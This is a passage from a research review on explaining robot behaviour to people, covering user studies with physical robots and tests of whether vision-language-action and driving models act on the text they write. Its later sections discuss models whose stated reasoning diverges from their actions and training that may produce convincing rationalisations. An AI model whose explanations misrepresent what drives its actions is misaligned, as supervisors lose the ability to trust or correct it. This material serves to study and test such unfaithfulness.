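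The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly on the immediate test (p = 0.528) or the delayed test (p = 0.873). They also did not differ significantly in regret, in how much their scores changed between the tests, or in how helpful or tiring they found the lessons. Yet the thesis's abstract says the findings suggest that viewing incorrect demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning "improves retention of the policy over time".

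That claim rests on a trend in the averages. Between the two tests, the number of correct routes rose in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that didn't. Regret fell most in the group that explained only its own answers. That group also lost the most people, with 8 of the 13 returning, so its average may have improved because weaker learners dropped out. Such small groups can't show that the methods fail, either. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40.

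The written explanations are more useful than the comparison between the groups. Most of the writers reasoned mainly about features and costs, and they generally predicted the robots' behaviour better than the others. Their reasoning may have helped them, or people who were good at the task may have found it easier to reason that way. The categories are also somewhat uncertain, since the two coders agreed on 78% of the explanations they both read.

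One learner explained a route by writing "[I'm] testing my theory of green's value", where green marked a recharging station. The learner drew the route to find out whether it was right. This was sensible, because learners received a correction for every wrong answer, but it creates a problem for systems that adapt to the learner. Lee and colleagues' particle filter treats a wrong route as evidence of what the learner believes, so it would count a guess as a firm belief, and the system might go on to correct a belief that the learner never held. Asking people how confident they are in each answer would be one way to distinguish guesses from beliefs.

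In pilot sessions, Narayan also noticed that people tended to call a test informative when it confirmed what they already believed. This may be one reason ratings are a poor guide to learning, since someone who is projecting would give the highest ratings to examples that leave the projection unchanged.

### Correction, attention or practice

Interaction might help by correcting each person's misconceptions, keeping their attention, or giving them practice at predicting the robot's behavior. Designers need to know which of these matters because practice requires only a fixed set of exercises with an answer key, while individual correction requires a model of each learner.

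Practice probably explains much of the gain in Lee and colleagues' study. Tests and corrections alone accounted for 0.13 of the 0.18 total reduction in regret, though neither step was significant by itself. Learners in those groups had also practiced the task used in the final test, drawing the robot's route on an unfamiliar map. People who saw only demonstrations did this for the first time in the final test.

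Comparing the full loop with tests and corrections alone doesn't isolate the effect of individual correction, because the full loop also gave extra practice to people who were doing badly. The groups had the same median number of interactions, but a struggling learner in the full loop would have had more than the median. The full loop's extra gain of 0.05 could come from better-chosen examples, more attempts, or chance.

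*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) separates individual correction from the other two more clearly. Forty people supervised a simulated rescue robot. Each first read one of five versions of the task description, all of which contained two errors. One version wrongly led readers to believe that refuelling was pointless and that driving through a puddle could break the robot. As the robot carried out its plan, everyone labelled each step as expected or unexpected, so both groups had the same task to keep them involved.

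For half of the participants, the system used these labels to infer which version they had read. Suppose it first gives each version a probability of 20%, and only readers of one version should be surprised when the robot refuels. If the system's predictions about labels are right 99% of the time, a single "unexpected" label raises the probability of that version to 96%. The system can then send the correction this reader needs. The other half received explanations chosen to make the plan understandable to readers of every version.

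People with individual explanations scored 3.45 out of 4 on a final quiz about the corrected facts, compared with 2.6 (p = 0.024). Guessing would have given an average score of 2. By the end they also found fewer of the robot's steps unexpected (0.65 against 1.45), and they finished sooner (101 seconds against 120).

However, the other group had to read corrections of errors they had never believed, so the individual explanations may have worked because they were short and left out irrelevant facts. The misconceptions were also artificial, because people had read them a few minutes earlier and knew that the robot's explanations would overrule them. A long-held belief, such as that machines should keep out of puddles, might be harder to give up. The quiz tested what people remembered about the task, not whether they could predict the robot's behaviour in a new situation.

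Qian and colleagues' small experiment with personalised summaries adds some support for individual correction. Both groups took the same quizzes, and the group given personalised examples understood the robots' objectives better. Individual correction is the best supported of the three explanations, because the groups in these two experiments did the same things and differed only in what the system showed them.

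The evidence about attention is the weakest. AI Teacher's users said that making requests kept them engaged, and Amitai and colleagues observed the same in people using ASQ-IT. But the three groups in Lee and colleagues' study did not report significantly different levels of focus (p = .21). Narayan found no clear benefit from writing explanations, although it should also make people think harder. Researchers could isolate the effect of asking by showing one group the exact examples that another group had requested, but none of these studies included such a group.

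### Questions that people do not think to ask

Qian and Unhelkar combined people's own requests with examples chosen by an algorithm, because people can't ask about what they don't suspect. Their results seem to weaken the case for adding the examples, since people who relied entirely on their own requests did about as well as people who also had the algorithm's help.

The experiment made asking unusually easy, though. Participants knew that an exam was coming and had 25 requests to use up, so they had a reason to explore even when nothing puzzled them. The interface also showed them what they could change, so they could remove the fire or the patient with a click without first suspecting that it mattered. The owner of a delivery robot has no set number of questions to use up and no such list of things to vary.

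Exploring without a hunch about where the robot will behave surprisingly is also inefficient when such behaviour is rare. If a robot does something unexpected in 2% of situations, 25 randomly chosen requests have only a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A learner will do much better only if they already know roughly where to look.

Surprise can prompt people to question a robot, but not reliably. In *Why?* (2021), an evaluation of a visual tool that answers questions about learned agents, participants found that one agent's unexpected behaviour made sense after they had asked about it. Chakraborti and colleagues' participants, however, often failed to ask for an explanation when the robot's plan was not the best one on their own map.

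People who are invited to question a robot often ask about things other than the reasons for its choices. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had considered various situations involving household robots. The largest category, 21.4% of the questions, was about details of how the robot was carrying out its task. Another 12.6% were about its capabilities, and 10.7% were about how well it had performed. Some people asked what the robot would do in hypothetical situations, the kind of question that most directly reveals a policy. People who described themselves as novices asked different questions from those with more experience, so a system designed around engineers' questions may not suit novices. Because the researchers asked everyone for questions, the data can't show how often people would ask without a prompt.

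Tests avoid much of this difficulty because the learner doesn't have to suspect anything. Suppose the system shows someone who would never drive through mud a single muddy patch with a four-step detour, and asks them to predict the robot's path. They will draw the detour and then see the robot go straight through. This works only if the designer anticipated the mistake, or at least included the relevant feature in the model. A system whose model includes only mud and steps would never test the belief about cargo, but someone who holds that belief tentatively could check it with one request for a run without a package.

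Combining tests with requests therefore covers more mistakes than either does alone. It would still miss mistakes about a condition that neither the designer nor the user has considered, such as a nearly flat battery that makes the robot stop avoiding mud.

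## Studies with physical robots

The program that runs a simulated robot can look up exactly where the mud is. A physical robot has to find the mud with its sensors, so its behaviour depends on what they detect as well as on its policy. In symbols, it takes the action

a = π(φ(z))

where z is the raw sensor input, φ is the software that turns this input into an estimate of the state, and π is the policy. Suppose the delivery robot mistakes wet tarmac for mud. Someone who has learned its policy perfectly from animations will expect it to drive straight on, but it will take the detour.

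Physical robots are slow, drop things, and take up space that people are using, so findings from studies done on screens may not hold for them. Many participants in published robot studies see the robot only on video, so there is less evidence about physical robots than the number of these studies suggests. In *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (2024), for example, 60 people judged a robot's explanations from online clips.

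### Learning from an animation and from the robot itself

Qian and Unhelkar (2024), in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, adapted their AI Teacher system to a physical robot, a Stretch RE-1. The robot picks up blocks from six places on a table and sorts them into two bins, one for tall blocks and one for small blocks. It takes tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green ones. The task has about 80,000 possible states. The policy came from value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, applied to a known reward function.

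As in the original system, users could watch the algorithm's examples or set up their own, but they could now see either kind on the robot as well as in an animation. The animation could show only scenes that fit the simulation, but with the robot, users could put anything on the table. One participant used a shoe, and another tried a green pack of gum and some green markers to see whether the robot would pick them up in place of green blocks.

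Six people took part in a pilot and averaged 45 out of 50 on a test. The main experiment had 24 participants from Rice University. One group learned from animations alone and the other from animations and the robot. No group learned from the robot alone, because Qian and Unhelkar had concluded from the pilot that people needed the animation to learn the robot's ordinary behaviour.

Fifteen of the 30 test questions were about ordinary scenes. Five of these reversed the usual task by having participants design a scene in which the robot would take a given action. The other 15 questions were about scenes outside the robot's model, with two objects in one place, unfamiliar objects or different lighting.

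| | Animation only | Animation and robot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, ordinary scenes | 97% | 100% |
| Correct answers, unexpected scenes | 75% | 81% |
| Examples watched as animations | 46.5 | 53.7 |
| Examples watched on the robot | none | 10.2 |
| Total learning time | 3.4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

The researchers expected the robot to help with the unexpected scenes. The difference on those scenes was about one question in 15 and was not significant (p = 0.20). The group with the robot also spent four times as long learning, so even a clear gain might have come from the extra time. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that the other group did well by correctly guessing that the robot would ignore objects it did not recognise.

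The near-perfect scores on ordinary scenes are limited evidence that the explanations helped. Every participant received explanations, so there is no baseline, and the policy is simple enough to describe in two sentences despite its 80,000 states. The researchers also asked these questions using the animation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people who learn from a screen can predict a physical robot in ordinary conditions.

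Participants, including those who had learned only from animations, rated the physical robot's importance to their learning at an average of 6.2 out of 7. One participant said that the physical robot "displays failure modes that the virtual robot does not". But watching an example took about 48 seconds on the robot and 6 seconds as an animation. It seems sensible to teach the policy on a screen and save the robot for demonstrating sensor errors, though the experiment was too small to establish that this works better.

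### Explanations while the robot is working

An explanation during a task competes with the task for the user's attention. In shared control, for example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what they are reaching for and helps them get there. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, used a controller that blends the two commands:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

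Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's, and α rises with the robot's confidence in its guess about the person's goal. Suppose someone pushes the arm left at 10 centimetres per second to reach a cup, but the robot is fairly confident that they want a bottle on the right and would move there at the same speed. With α = 0.7, the arm moves right at 4 centimetres per second. Unless the robot displays its guess, the person can't easily tell why the arm is resisting.

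In the experiment, 25 people recruited on a university campus used a Kinova Gen3 arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a more cluttered table. Each person tried the arm with no assistance, with assistance but no display, and with four displays of the robot's guess:

| | Sparse | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| On a tablet | a box around the likeliest object | a box and a confidence score for every candidate |
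| Through headphones | the object's name whenever the guess changed | every candidate above 40% confidence, with its score |

The robot's guess was right more of the time with any of the four displays than with no display, and it changed less often. The displays did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the robot's best guess was enough to get these improvements. The controller was the same throughout, so the displays must have worked by changing how people steered. Someone who sees the box land on the wrong object can push more decisively towards the right one.

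These measures capture how well the robot understood the person. The evidence about how well participants understood the robot comes from their ratings, because Belsare and colleagues did not ask them to predict what the arm would do. Participants said that the visual displays helped them understand the robot's plan more than speech did, and that they trusted the robot more with the displays than with speech. However, only the sparse visual display in the recycling task raised trust significantly compared with assistance alone (5.5 against 4.6 out of 7).

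The best amount of detail seemed to depend on the task. For the shelves, 52% of people preferred the rich visual display and 24% the sparse one. For the recycling, 16% preferred the rich display and 48% the sparse one. One person said of the confidence scores in the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers". A voice is harder to ignore than numbers on a screen, and almost nobody preferred the rich spoken version. Some people liked the short spoken updates, though, because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

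Speech has a clearer advantage when the user can't see the robot. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, asked 30 people to send a Stretch 3 robot to another room for water, chips or fruit. In one condition, the Stretch reported nothing unless the task finally failed. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the participant and described each stage, such as navigating, searching or grasping, in speech and on its tablet. If the Stretch failed, Pepper told the participant and asked whether to try again.

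Participants rated the system's clarity at 4.3 out of 5 with Pepper's reports and 3.1 without them, and 83% preferred having the reports. The reports and confirmations added about 16 seconds to the start of each task. Total time did not differ significantly (187 seconds with reports and 196 without), but this may have been due to chance, since the Stretch needed more attempts to grasp objects in the silent condition.

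The share of time participants spent looking at something relevant to the task rose from 16% to 85%, which Zhao and colleagues count as a benefit. However, people may send a robot to fetch something so that they can do something else in the meantime, and a system that holds their attention for most of the trip defeats that purpose. The researchers did not measure workload. The two conditions also differed in how much control people had, because only Pepper asked for permission to retry, so some of the improvement in the ratings may have come from being consulted.

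### Before or after a failure

A robot can explain a failure after it happens or warn that it is about to happen. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared the two using a Fetch robot that picks up a screw and places it in a kit of gearbox parts. The robot follows a behaviour tree, a hand-built diagram that breaks the task into steps. To produce the early warnings, the researchers added checks on the assumptions behind each step, such as that the tray for the finished kit is within reach. If a check fails, the robot gives the reason and says what it will be unable to do as a result.

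A second version of the robot lacks these checks and detects a problem only when a step fails. It then reports which step failed and why, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. A third version says only that it could not complete its task. Each of 186 people watched three online videos, one for each version, and chose the cause of each failure from a list. The table gives the share who chose correctly.

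| Actual cause | No explanation | Explanation afterwards | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The warnings were clearly better, and 127 of the 186 people preferred them. But they came earlier and contained more information. A person told that the tray is out of reach can repeat this when asked for the cause, whereas a person told that the robot could not place the screw still has to work it out. To isolate the effect of timing, the robot would have to give the same reason at both moments.

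What the robot said seems to have affected how people judged its timing. It spoke at the same point in the two versions without a warning, but people rated the timing as more appropriate when it named the failed step (4.4 against 3.8 out of 7). Without an explanation, people were also too confident that they knew the cause of the failure. They rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7 on average, although no more than a third of them were right for two of the three failures.

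A person working beside a robot may already see what has gone wrong. In Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people took turns with a TIAGo robot to place the pieces of six large tangram puzzles. The experimenters made the robot fail in three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or moved its arm as if carrying a piece it had failed to grip. After each failure, it either said nothing, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or explained the exact mistake. Each participant experienced all three responses.

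After a misplaced or dropped piece, people trusted the robot significantly more if it had said something. They did not trust it significantly more after the full explanation than after the vague apology, even though the robot also corrected its mistake when it gave the full explanation. After a freeze, the response made no significant difference. Perhaps the details added little because participants could see the misplaced piece in front of them. The measures also differ from those in the video study. Tabatabaei and colleagues asked people to rate the robot's trustworthiness and intelligence, but did not test whether participants could diagnose its failures or predict the next one.

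They also compared people who saw the same failure three times with people who saw three different ones. A familiar failure is easier to anticipate, so it might do less harm. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated the robot less intelligent, but the difference was only just significant and had disappeared by the third failure. Trust ratings did not differ significantly at either point. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports smaller falls in both trust and perceived intelligence when the failures were all of one kind.

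An explanation may also take time to have an effect. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer game with 38 players in which a firefighting robot refused to help the player immediately. Trust fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time if it did. Measuring trust only just after the refusal would have missed this benefit. The game was on a screen, so it is still unclear whether trust recovers the same way when a person is waiting beside a physical robot.

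### Explanations that help people teach

People who teach a robot by demonstration need to know what it has learned so far. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) tested whether showing them this helps. The 26 participants attended in person, but the "robot" was a marker on a laptop grid, so the study provides no direct evidence about physical robots. It does measure whether people can predict a policy they have taught.

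Participants gave demonstrations, five at a time, of how to reach one of two goals. The system inferred a reward function from the demonstrations and computed a policy from it. Half of the participants then watched five of the robot's own runs, with successes and failures in roughly the same proportions as the policy's overall results. If the policy succeeded from 70% of starting positions, for example, they would see three successes and two failures. The other half saw no runs until the end, but both groups could see the robot's overall success rate.

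After the first round, both groups predicted which goal the robot would reach, if any, from five new starting positions. The people who had seen no runs got 1.9 out of 5 right on average, barely more than the 1.7 expected from guessing among three options, even though they had just taught the robot themselves. Those who had watched runs got 3.3 right. They also predicted the robot's next move better (2.3 against 1.5 out of 5).

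By the end, the scores for goals had risen to 4.8 and 3.9. This later comparison is harder to interpret because everyone who watched the runs eventually taught the robot to succeed from every starting position, while some of the others did not. A robot that always reaches a goal is easier to predict, since "no goal" is never the right answer. The scores after the first round are better evidence that watching the runs improved people's understanding. The goal scores exclude six people because of a data error.

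Watching the runs also made people more efficient teachers, probably because they could see where the robot needed help. One participant said that the robot was "not going to learn from one side". Some people who did not see the runs kept repeating a route that the robot already knew. Still, the two groups gave similar ratings for mental demand and for how well they understood the robot.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* compares showing with telling in a test with a physical robot. Twelve people guided a Franka arm by hand to carry a mug across a table. They knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The robot's earlier training had left one of these aims unclear. Before each set of three new demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the aim it was unsure of, for example by saying,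 "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

The learned reward function improved on average only after the aim was named, when its score rose by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot had shown its behaviour. People who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. They had seen only one run, though, so the result doesn't show that naming the aim would work better than showing a set of runs chosen by a teaching algorithm.

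The improvement also depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. Its learning algorithm treats the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, wᵢ is its reward weight, and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstration says almost nothing about wᵢ. After naming the laptop, the robot could reasonably set a high β for the laptop and low ones for everything else. When the researchers analysed the same demonstrations with equal attention to every feature, the score fell by 0.017, much as it did in the other conditions.

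This seems to be because people concentrated on the aim the robot had named and became less careful about the others. Their demonstrations are then more useful to an algorithm that accounts for this focus, but not to one built on the assumption that they attended to everything. When the researchers applied the unequal weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. The explanation therefore helped largely by providing information that the algorithm could use to interpret the demonstrations.

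The experimenters also made sure the robot always named the right aim. Outside the experiment, the robot would have to infer the aim from how much each feature varied across earlier demonstrations. If it named the laptop when it should have named the person, the teacher would take less care to keep the arm away from the person, and the algorithm would discount what the demonstrations showed about the arm's distance from the person.

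Naming the aim did not significantly reduce workload, perhaps because moving the arm took the same effort in every condition. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the robot's own run, and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked the run said it gave them a concrete path to correct.

### When the robot is the one that is mistaken

An explanation can reveal that the robot's beliefs are wrong and the user's are right. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted arm in which the robot and the user can correct each other. The system uses a language model to estimate the disagreement from the user's question, whereas formal model reconciliation usually assumes that the robot knows what the user believes.

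Suppose the user asks why the robot can't pour into the green mug. The program checks whether the robot has general knowledge of such a mug, whether pouring is in fact possible now, and whether the robot has located this mug in the room. If these checks don't explain the problem, the program looks for an unmet condition, such as the robot not believing that it is holding the thermos. The robot gives this as the reason, and the user can say so if the reason is wrong. The program then corrects the robot's record, and the arm offers to pour.

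The experimenters demonstrated this on the real arm themselves. They measured accuracy on a digital twin, a simulation of the same robot, running each of 40 recorded situations three times. The system was right every time about objects the robot had failed to locate, and 79% of the time about unmet conditions. Some of the errors came from the robot's internal labels. For example, the robot listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes misidentified the cabinet as a bag. Adding a glossary of such labels raised accuracy to 92%.

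These figures average the judgements of one of the researchers and a language model. The two agreed closely, but the same model had produced the answers, so it wasn't an independent judge.

Letting users overrule the robot also creates a safety problem that these accuracy tests do not cover. If the robot has recorded a microwave as closed and the user insists that it is open, the program changes the record to open. This helps when the robot's camera is wrong, but if the user is wrong, the robot may drive its gripper into the closed door. Checking again with the camera before accepting the correction would reduce the risk, though it would not help if the camera had caused the disagreement.

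### Short sessions, similar users and simple policies

None of these studies tested people who had lived or worked with a robot for any length of time. Reported session lengths range from about 20 to 75 minutes. No published study appears to have tested whether explaining a robot's policy helps people who use it in a home, hospital or factory. *Introducing M* (2026), which presents a new social robot, does however cite long field studies of robots in schools, care settings and the homes of autistic children, and notes that effects such as rapport and changes in behaviour emerge over weeks or months. It also explains that such studies are hard to run because robots break down, faults often require a visit, and researchers have to protect the privacy of the people around the robot.

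Most participants who met a robot in person were students, university staff or others recruited on campus. Belsare et al. and Besch et al. developed their systems partly or wholly for people with motor impairments, but neither group tested them with such users. Someone who depends on a robot arm every day may want less explanation than a first-time laboratory visitor, or may need much more detail about rare failures.

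The behaviour people had to understand was also simple. The sorting robot followed a short list of priorities, the Fetch robot a hand-built behaviour tree, and the tangram robot a script for its failures. The Franka arm learned from people, but its reward function had only four features, which the participants already knew. No study in this group tried to explain a large neural network that turns camera images into movements, like the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model that controlled Apptronik's humanoids in the Mercedes-Benz pilot. In such a robot, perception may be impossible to separate from decision-making, and there may be no list of features or failed steps from which to build an explanation.

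Direct evidence about safety is missing too. Tabatabaei and colleagues chose failures that could not hurt anyone, and told participants not to touch anything while the robot was moving. *Robots That Know What to Ask* comes closest to measuring safety, scoring the reward function partly on whether it would keep the arm away from a person. None of the studies measured whether people given an explanation stayed out of the robot's way more reliably or stopped it sooner when it was about to do harm.

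## Tests of whether an explanation is true to the policy

Most of the physical robots described so far took their explanations from programs that recorded why an action had happened or failed. In the Franka study, the experimenters made sure the robot named the right aim. A neural network that turns camera images into movements keeps no such record. Engineers can attach an explanation to it or train it to write one, but nobody can tell from the wording whether the explanation reflects what determined the action.

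Suppose a delivery robot turns aside and its screen reads "mud ahead, taking the detour". The owner can see the mud and the detour, and has no reason to doubt the message. If the robot is actually avoiding dark ground rather than mud, the owner's predictions may still be right, so someone has to test the robot, not the owner, to expose the error. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from research on language models, where Jacovi and Goldberg separated faithful explanations from merely plausible ones and argued that establishing faithfulness requires an intervention.

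### Changing the cause or changing the text

An experimenter can change what the explanation cites, or the explanation itself, and see whether the robot acts differently. In an invented example, three delivery robots all show the message about mud. The table gives the number of detours in 100 runs.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on the route, robot's own message | 95 | 95 | 95 |
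| Dry, dark tarmac in place of the mud | 5 | 5 | 93 |
| Mud on the route, message replaced by "path clear, going straight" | 8 | 94 | 94 |

Only Robot A acts on the message it writes. Robot B does avoid mud, but its message has no effect on its route. Separate processes produce the two and happen to agree, so the message could become wrong without any change in the driving. Robot C's message is false, because the robot avoids dark ground whether or not there is mud.

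An owner who wants to know what the robot reacts to needs the test with the tarmac. A supervisor who wants to correct the robot by editing its message, or stop it after reading a bad plan, needs the test with the replaced message.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition of faithfulness for robots that write before they act. For the last step of the text, it amounts to

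p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where a is the action, o is what the cameras show, z is the text, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the text instead of letting the robot write it. Once the text is fixed, the camera image must make no further difference. If the experimenter overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right.

Few people would want a car to meet this standard completely. If its text wrongly describes the road as clear, the car should still brake for a pedestrian. Letting the car act partly independently of its text makes it safer, but also makes the text a less complete explanation.

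Replacing text can also disturb a robot for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning, so these experiments need controls. Nguyen and colleagues fed each model's own text back through their replacement procedure and found no change in 24 experiments. Another control is to insert nonsense. If nonsense has the same effect as sensible text, the robot is reacting to the presence of certain words and not to what they mean. A null result also needs careful interpretation, because the camera image may determine the action in one scene but not in another.

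### Robots that write before they move

Some vision-language-action models, the type that ran the humanoids in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, first generate a few sentences that name the objects in view, describe how far the task has got and state the next move. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The models then compute the movement from the images, the instruction and the chain of thought.

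*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports an early test of editing a robot's written reasoning. When the robot made a mistake, such as confusing a hammer with a screwdriver, a person could object in ordinary language. ChatGPT then rewrote the reasoning to reflect the objection, and the robot kept the corrected version for five steps. Success on three difficult kinds of task rose from 32% to 80%, which would be hard to explain if the robot's actions did not depend on the text.

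But *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that robots trained to write out their reasoning keep their improved performance when they skip the writing at run time, which also makes them faster. The training may simply help the network form better internal representations. Improved performance after such training therefore does not show that a robot acts on its explanations.

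Speed and faithfulness conflict here. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) sometimes left out the text during training so that the policy would not depend on it. This is sensible because a robot that relies on its text will perform worse when the text is wrong, but it also makes the text less useful to anyone reading it to learn what the robot will do next.

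### Two experiments on the same robot arm

DeepThinkVLA controls a robot arm and writes new text before each group of ten movements. Two teams edited this text in simulated tabletop tasks, and their results seem to conflict.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran the same 100 episodes with several different texts:

| Text supplied to the arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
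| Its own | 86% |
| A correct account of the scene | 89% |
| Its own, with the action reversed ("grasp" becomes "release") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The edits did change the gripper command from the original run in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but gibberish changed it about as often as a reversed action did.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the arm's own text with its movements in a larger set of 1,509 episodes. When the text described a grasp or a release, the gripper moved in the stated direction 9% of the time and in the opposite direction 15% of the time. In the other 76% of cases, it moved by no more than 2 millimetres. Many of those cases may not be real mismatches, because the researchers searched for keywords, and the text can mention picking up a pot while the arm is still moving towards it.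 The keyword search is less likely to explain the movements in the opposite direction. When the text described opening the gripper, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that the text the arm wrote strongly affected whether it succeeded. They chose ten tasks that share one scene, so that the camera image alone can't show which task the arm should do. A program then swapped object names, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". The arm usually failed when both the instruction and the text were wrong. When the researchers left the instruction wrong but supplied the text that the arm would have written for the right one, success rose by 47.8 percentage points, with gains in all ten tasks. It remained 38.0 points below the normal level, so the correct text recovered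 a little over half of the loss. When the instruction was correct but the text named the wrong objects, success fell by 20.8 points.

The two sets of results are compatible if the arm uses its text to decide which object to go for and mostly ignores the gripper information in it. Object names matter most when neither the image nor the instruction settles the goal. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, and in most of their benchmark's tasks, the scene largely determines the goal. Their object-swapping condition still reached 87%, which may be compatible with the 20.8-point loss because only about a quarter of the 1,509 episodes came from the group of tasks that Trinh and colleagues studied. If the 100 episodes had the same mix, a 20.8-point loss on those tasks would lower the overall average by about 5 points, close to the limit of what the experiment could detect.

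Someone supervising this arm could therefore learn something from its text about which object it is targeting, but should not rely on a line like "release the bowl" to know when the bowl will drop. Making the text more accurate doesn't fix this. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that predicts errors in the text as it is being written and steers the wording. The monitor raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69% to 90%, but the arm completed 78% of its tasks with the monitor and 79% without it.

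### Driving models whose text looks right

Comparing a car's text with its driving can give the wrong impression of which car is acting on its text. Nguyen and colleagues tested the driving models ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator. ORION's stated intention agreed with its driving at least 74% of the time at every distance from every hazard. Alpamayo's agreement varied much more, falling to 13% at medium range from a stopped car blocking its lane, partly because the car had already slowed to a crawl while its stated intention was still to slow down. A passenger reading the screen would probably have found ORION more convincing.

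The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. They measured how far ahead the model planned to be after three seconds.

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps at which the planned distance fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The text written before braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
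| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text influences its driving, but not through the text's meaning. A text that the researchers wrote to make ORION accelerate also made it brake more.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. A text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 metres, one about a car shortened it by 0.39, and one calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08. In continuous driving, the text about a car left it 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. These figures probably overstate the effect on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real camera footage and the unfamiliar simulator images may have made it rely more on the text.

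An earlier version, Alpamayo R1, reacted three to five times less strongly than version 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues credit the difference to a round of training meant to make text and action consistent. But version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Karnik and colleagues found that correcting Alpamayo 1.5's text also improved its driving in a different simulator. In one scene, the car kept going at a yellow left-turn arrow because it had attended to the green light for traffic going straight. With corrected text, it slowed to a stop. Across 300 difficult recordings, their monitor reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%. They chose those recordings because the uncorrected car had strayed far from the human driver's path, so a second attempt would probably have gone somewhat better anyway. A rival method given the same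 computing time also brought the car closer to the human path but left collisions at 15.3%, which suggests that the choice of recordings doesn't fully explain the fall in collisions. Over all 888 recordings, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

### Adding a hazard to the road

Foutter and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They took 66 real driving scenes and used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. A car whose explanations are faithful should change both its text and its path because of the hazard.

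Alpamayo 1.5's text responded suitably to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its planned path did so in 15.4%. Both did so, with the text giving the hazard as the reason, in only 4.6%. In one scene, the model wrote that it would yield to the cyclist, then steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

The researchers trained their own model to be more consistent, and it scored 7.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes that is about five successes compared with three. None of the models' training data included artificially generated images, so the unfamiliar pictures may partly explain the low scores.

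Their training method uses a second network, called Pinocchio, to check five links: from the scene to its description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre, and from both the manoeuvre and the justification to the path. Compared with training on path accuracy alone, rewarding the driving model for passing these checks raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 43% to 61% but increased the average path error by about 4%.

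Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful text would pass all five checks, and acknowledge that a well-made rationalisation would too. Training a robot to write text that matches its actions may teach it to act on the text, or to write better rationalisations. Observers would find either result more convincing than before, so the intervention tests are even more necessary after such training. The same caution applies to filtering actions at run time. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's plan and the outcome of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". Its method selects candidate actions that follow the written plan, so the plan has a real influence on what the robot does, but only among the actions the policy has already proposed.

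Training a model to drive may also make it worse at answering questions about cause and effect. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) compares driving models with the general-purpose models they are based on. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on these questions.

### Saliency maps and internal features

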